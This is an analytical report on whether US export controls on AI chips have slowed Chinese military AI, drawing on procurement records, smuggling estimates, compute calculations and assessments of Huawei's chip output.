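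Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described in *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (American Affairs, 2024) how the controls had changed Chinese chipmakers' incentives. Beijing had long urged them to buy Chinese equipment, but they preferred foreign machines that worked better. Once they could no longer count on those machines, they had a commercial reason to work with local suppliers. The controls could therefore have sped up Beijing's policy, even though the policy came first.

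How fast China can replace American chips also depends on its access to chipmaking equipment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on this equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. A government could allow sales of finished chips to China while blocking sales of the equipment, or restrict both, as BIS did in 2022. Critics who warn that chip controls encourage Chinese substitutes therefore need to explain why Chinese factories would catch up despite the equipment controls.

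### Beijing's objection

The Chinese government rejects the military rationale. The day after BIS announced the October 2022 rule, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to hold down Chinese companies and preserve its technological dominance. She said the restrictions would also hurt American companies. After the memory chip controls of December 2024, the commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security. China had already challenged the 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization, and the United States had answered that the organization was not the place to settle national security matters.

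Some American statements and policies give Beijing's objection some support. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The January 2026 rule ties China's chip supply to America's, which protects a lead in AI generally. Scott told the Senate hearing that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner.

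American officials reply that they cannot separate the civilian and military sides of Chinese AI, because military-civil fusion is meant to join them. They have not restricted some commercial uses. BIS, for example, exempted recommendation systems from its rule on rented computing. China also restricts trade for security reasons. In December 2024, the day after its commerce ministry's complaint, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military equipment.

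Neither government's motives determine whether the controls work. The controls could slow the PLA or fail to, whether Washington is seeking an economic advantage or is concerned only with the military threat. Beijing's complaint is strongest when a rule heavily burdens civilian companies but has little military effect, so assessing the complaint also depends partly on evidence about the PLA.

### The facts in dispute

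Four questions of fact divide these positions:

- Does the PLA use American chips in quantity? Mulvenon believes that it relies on them, while Huang used to say that it could not. Heavy use would make the direct route important. Light use would leave the military case resting on civilian models.
- Does the PLA's AI depend on civilian models? McFaul and Bresnick's argument for restricting civilian sales needs the PLA to put these models to serious military use, and to gain from newer ones. Trials with translation and office software would be weaker support.
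- Have the controls reduced China's compute? Smuggling, rented chips abroad and stockpiles could make up for much of what exporters no longer sell. If Chinese companies have about as much computing as they would have had without the rules, the controls cannot have slowed the PLA through them.
- Can Chinese chips fill the gap? Huang and the critics at the Center for Strategic and International Studies expect restriction to help Chinese suppliers. What matters for the PLA is how soon those suppliers can make enough good chips, and whether they would have done so as quickly with Nvidia still in the market.

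## Evidence on whether the controls have slowed Chinese military AI

The PLA does not publish how many AI chips it has. Most public evidence on its chip buying comes from procurement notices, in which a buyer asks for bids or announces a winner. Analysts estimate China's total computing power from trade statistics, factory capacity and company disclosures.

### American chips in PLA procurement

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examines more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. John Costello is a former White House cyber official who now works for WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. More than 540 of the records name a chip model. According to WireScreen's announcement of the study, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the A100 appears in 177 records, the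 A800 in 70, the H100 in 58, and the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, in 17.

The buyers came from nearly every branch of the PLA. In January 2024, for example, a unit of the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare, asked for four servers with A100 chips that had to run a password-cracking program. The National University of Defense Technology awarded the largest contract in the study, worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million), to a Chinese distributor for a cluster of 474 servers.

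WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages, so the controls made buying harder. Military buyers responded by using intermediaries, including shell companies, and by renting computing power from commercial data centres. Chips named in the October 2022 and October 2023 rules kept appearing in the records after those dates.

The counts are weaker evidence of the controls' effect than they may seem. Some of the records predate the controls, and the A100 was legal to sell to most Chinese buyers for about two years. A record can also cover one chip or hundreds. A shortage could even increase the number of records, if tenders fail and buyers publish them again.

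Another gap is that, in some cases, the records show suppliers agreed to provide the chips but do not confirm that the chips arrived, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Costello told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The number of agreed sales makes that claim plausible, but a contract award cannot prove it.

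McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware made between 2023 and 2026, mostly for chips to install on the buyer's own premises. They could not estimate how many American chips the PLA uses. In a July 2025 notice, the buyer asked for a server with Nvidia H20s to run simulations, which could include modelling weapons. In a July 2024 notice, the buyer asked for time on a supercomputer whose owner could also supply A100s or the older V100.

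Nvidia argues that the amounts are too small to matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. The comparison is fair for the largest AI systems but not for the PLA's smaller projects. Public notices also omit secret purchases, so the PLA may have more chips than the notices show.

### Universities with military ties

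Some Chinese universities do research for the PLA and train engineers for arms makers. Bloomberg reviewed procurement records in 2026 and found at least seven such universities seeking H200s. Two of them, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, wanted to rent the chips for their cyber security schools. Both are on the Entity List and belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the defence industry.

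The earliest request dated from June 2025, about six months before Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. Bloomberg could not establish whether any of the universities obtained the chips, and it found no evidence that they had broken American export rules.

The evidence is firmer for older chips. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Reuters findings reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. BIS had restricted the A100 almost three years earlier.

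*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American research group C4ADS, looked at a wider set of universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Kondi considers the total an undercount because it includes only chips named in the documents.

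The stated purposes of these purchases are often civilian. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists an awarded contract for four A100s to manage communications, and a request from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The university has also supplied a ship design institute that belongs to a state arms maker. A server bought for the port could later be used for naval research, but this link is weak evidence that it will be.

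Other notices have a stated purpose closer to military work. In July 2026, The Wire China reported that Northwestern Polytechnical University had asked for servers that could process drone data, with chips matching Nvidia's specifications. It also found that 23 of Nvidia's listed partners in China had won bids since 2022 to supply organizations on the Entity List for their military ties. The average contract was worth about $250,000. Not all of the contracts included Nvidia products. The article drew on WireScreen's database, so it is not an independent check on Costello's findings.

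### Chinese commercial models in PLA requests

In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province published the request McFaul and Bresnick cite for a cyberattack training ground. The system had to work with DeepSeek and other large models, and its required functions included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Other notices specified DeepSeek models for commanding unmanned vehicles and for propaganda and "psychological attack". In August 2025 a unit requested a DeepSeek system whose tasks would include analysing flight paths and comparing images.

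The Anhui notice appeared about two months after DeepSeek released R1, so military units can evidently take an interest in a new commercial model within months. If the controls delay such models, the delay could soon affect the PLA too.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2025 study from the same Georgetown centre, helps show how far the PLA depends on civilian suppliers. It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA had awarded, which are better evidence of who supplies the PLA than requests are. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were companies outside the traditional defence sector that reported no state ownership. However, the contracts covered much more than language models, so this figure doesn't measure the share of military AI that depends on advanced chips.

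It is harder to tell whether the controls have held back the models. A joint congressional report released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November described Chinese models as performing close to the world's best. It also found that much of their apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. If so, this extraction, known as distillation, may have made up for part of the chip shortage.

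### What 16 chips can do

The PLA laboratory that requested 16 H100s, in May 2025, wanted to study how objects appear to radar-like and infrared sensors, using two language models. The larger was a DeepSeek model with 70 billion *parameters* (internal numbers). Stored at two bytes each, they take up:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so two chips can hold the model, with 20 GB left over for the calculations. With all 16 chips, the laboratory could run eight copies at once. The second model, Alibaba's Qwen-32B, needs 64 GB, so it fits on one chip.

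Training a leading model is far beyond such a laboratory. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from December 2024, put the final training run of that model at about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100 for this work, but its links to other chips are slower. Sixteen chips running day and night provide:

16 × 24 × 365 = 140,160 chip-hours a year

At that rate, training DeepSeek-V3 on the 16 chips would take about 20 years, not counting the earlier experiments. But the same chips could run the finished model. It has 671 billion parameters, most of which can be stored at one byte each, so it needs roughly 671 GB of the chips' 1,280 GB of memory.

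Adapting a model takes more computing power than running it but less than training one from scratch. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics told Bloomberg that one server with eight H200s would be enough to adapt a leading Chinese open model for cyber operations or autonomous weapons development. Small chip purchases are therefore enough to run and adapt models, but not to train leading ones.

The laboratory's larger model probably received part of its original training in the United States. DeepSeek's published 70-billion-parameter model is a version of Llama, which the American company Meta trained and released. Chip controls could not have kept the PLA from using it.

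The 474-node cluster is a possible exception to the pattern of small purchases. The contract works out at roughly $116,000 per node, less than half the typical price of a server with eight H100s, so the cluster probably had fewer or weaker AI chips and may have relied mainly on ordinary processors. With eight H800s per node, it could have completed DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about a month.

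A small laboratory can also rent a large amount of computing without owning a large cluster. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract worth about $2.8 million for computing time on AI chips in a Chinese data centre, according to WireScreen. At the $2 per hour that DeepSeek estimated for an H800, the contract would buy 1.4 million chip-hours, half of what DeepSeek-V3's final training run used. The PLA probably wanted the time for many smaller jobs rather than one large run.

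### China's total computing power

Chinese companies' large-scale training depends on the chips they can obtain. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created, called China's gap in compute "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips" in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026; quoted in Stan (2026), *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). The commission said China also trailed in advanced chipmaking, memory, chipmaking equipment and the software that developers use to program Nvidia's chips.

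This finding supports the view that the controls have worked at the national level. However, the gap between the two countries does not measure how much computing power China has lost to the controls. American companies spend far more on data centres, so China might have had less computing power than the United States even without them. The finding also does not establish how much the shortage affects the PLA, which could get priority when chips are scarce.

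*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the American research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates how US policy could change the American advantage in computing power. It compares computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad. If Washington takes a more commercial approach and lets Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers, the advantage would peak at 7 to 1 in 2027. If Washington stops smuggling and unlicensed rentals and withdraws permission to sell the H200, the advantage would reach 12 to 1 that year. Assuming the same American total in both cases, China would have about 40 percent less computing power under strict enforcement than under the commercial approach.

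Erich Grunewald estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely now make up almost half of China's AI compute. The controls may therefore have caused a real shortage while missing a very large number of chips.

No one can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates vary widely. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but customs records often disagree for other reasons, and servers do not always contain AI chips.

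Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a much higher figure in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They say that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is roughly a million chips if each one, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.5 kilowatts. Part of their evidence is that servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers. The data also include some ordinary servers, and the firm relies partly on private sources.

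Reuters found more direct evidence in Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion that use restricted Nvidia chips (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). That figure covers more than chips, so it cannot simply be added to the trade estimates.

The PLA could benefit from chips rented to Chinese companies. The Singapore company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented some to Alibaba, whose Qwen models appear in PLA requests. Grunewald writes that Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of the chips in an audit, but later said it had identified substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia, Alibaba could have used the rented ones to train models that the PLA later copied. No public evidence connects a particular military model to Megaspeed's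 chips.

Licensed sales also added to China's supply. Grunewald estimated in early November that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy. Nvidia then disclosed $2.4 billion in third-quarter sales of licensed chips from the H200's generation, according to Stan. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, so Grunewald's estimate may be too low.

Huawei is the main domestic alternative. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) judge in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's chipmaking machines can almost certainly print millions of advanced *dies* in 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon, which Huawei still has to package with fast memory to make an AI chip. SemiAnalysis expects Huawei to make millions of chips this year.

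David Feith, who favours the controls, testified in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. On that ratio, a million Huawei chips would have as much computing power as 125,000 to 200,000 of Nvidia's. That is still more than enough for most of the military projects in the procurement records, although civilian companies want the same chips.

The balance could change by 2030. Rhodium Group projects that, under strict enforcement, the American advantage that year will be 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. These projections suggest that the controls on chipmaking equipment may eventually matter more to the PLA than the controls on finished chips.

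### Delays in military research

The closest thing to direct evidence of a delay comes from the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a leading research institute of the PLA's Cyberspace Force. BIS put it on the Entity List in 2019 for developing military supercomputers. Costello told The New York Times that the institute seemed to have more trouble getting chips after the 2022 and 2023 controls. Some of its tenders for American AI technology failed, and it had to reissue them in a different form.

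Costello said the PLA lowered some of its technical requirements and took about a year to adapt to the controls. This suggests the controls delayed some purchases and left some buyers with weaker machines. The effect on research could be smaller, because a laboratory waiting for new chips can keep using old ones, or larger if a project needs all its chips before it can begin.

None of these studies measures how long the controls have delayed a PLA weapon, command system or research project. Measuring that delay would require the project's original schedule, the date it produced a working system, and evidence that a lack of chips caused the delay. Procurement notices may include the original schedule, but rarely the other two.

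A change of supplier is also hard to interpret. The PLA has awarded contracts to companies that advertised their use of Huawei's AI chips, according to an analysis by the American research group Jamestown Foundation, cited in The New York Times. The buyers may have been unable to get Nvidia chips. But China also encourages its military to buy domestic technology, so some buyers might have chosen Huawei even if American chips had been freely available.
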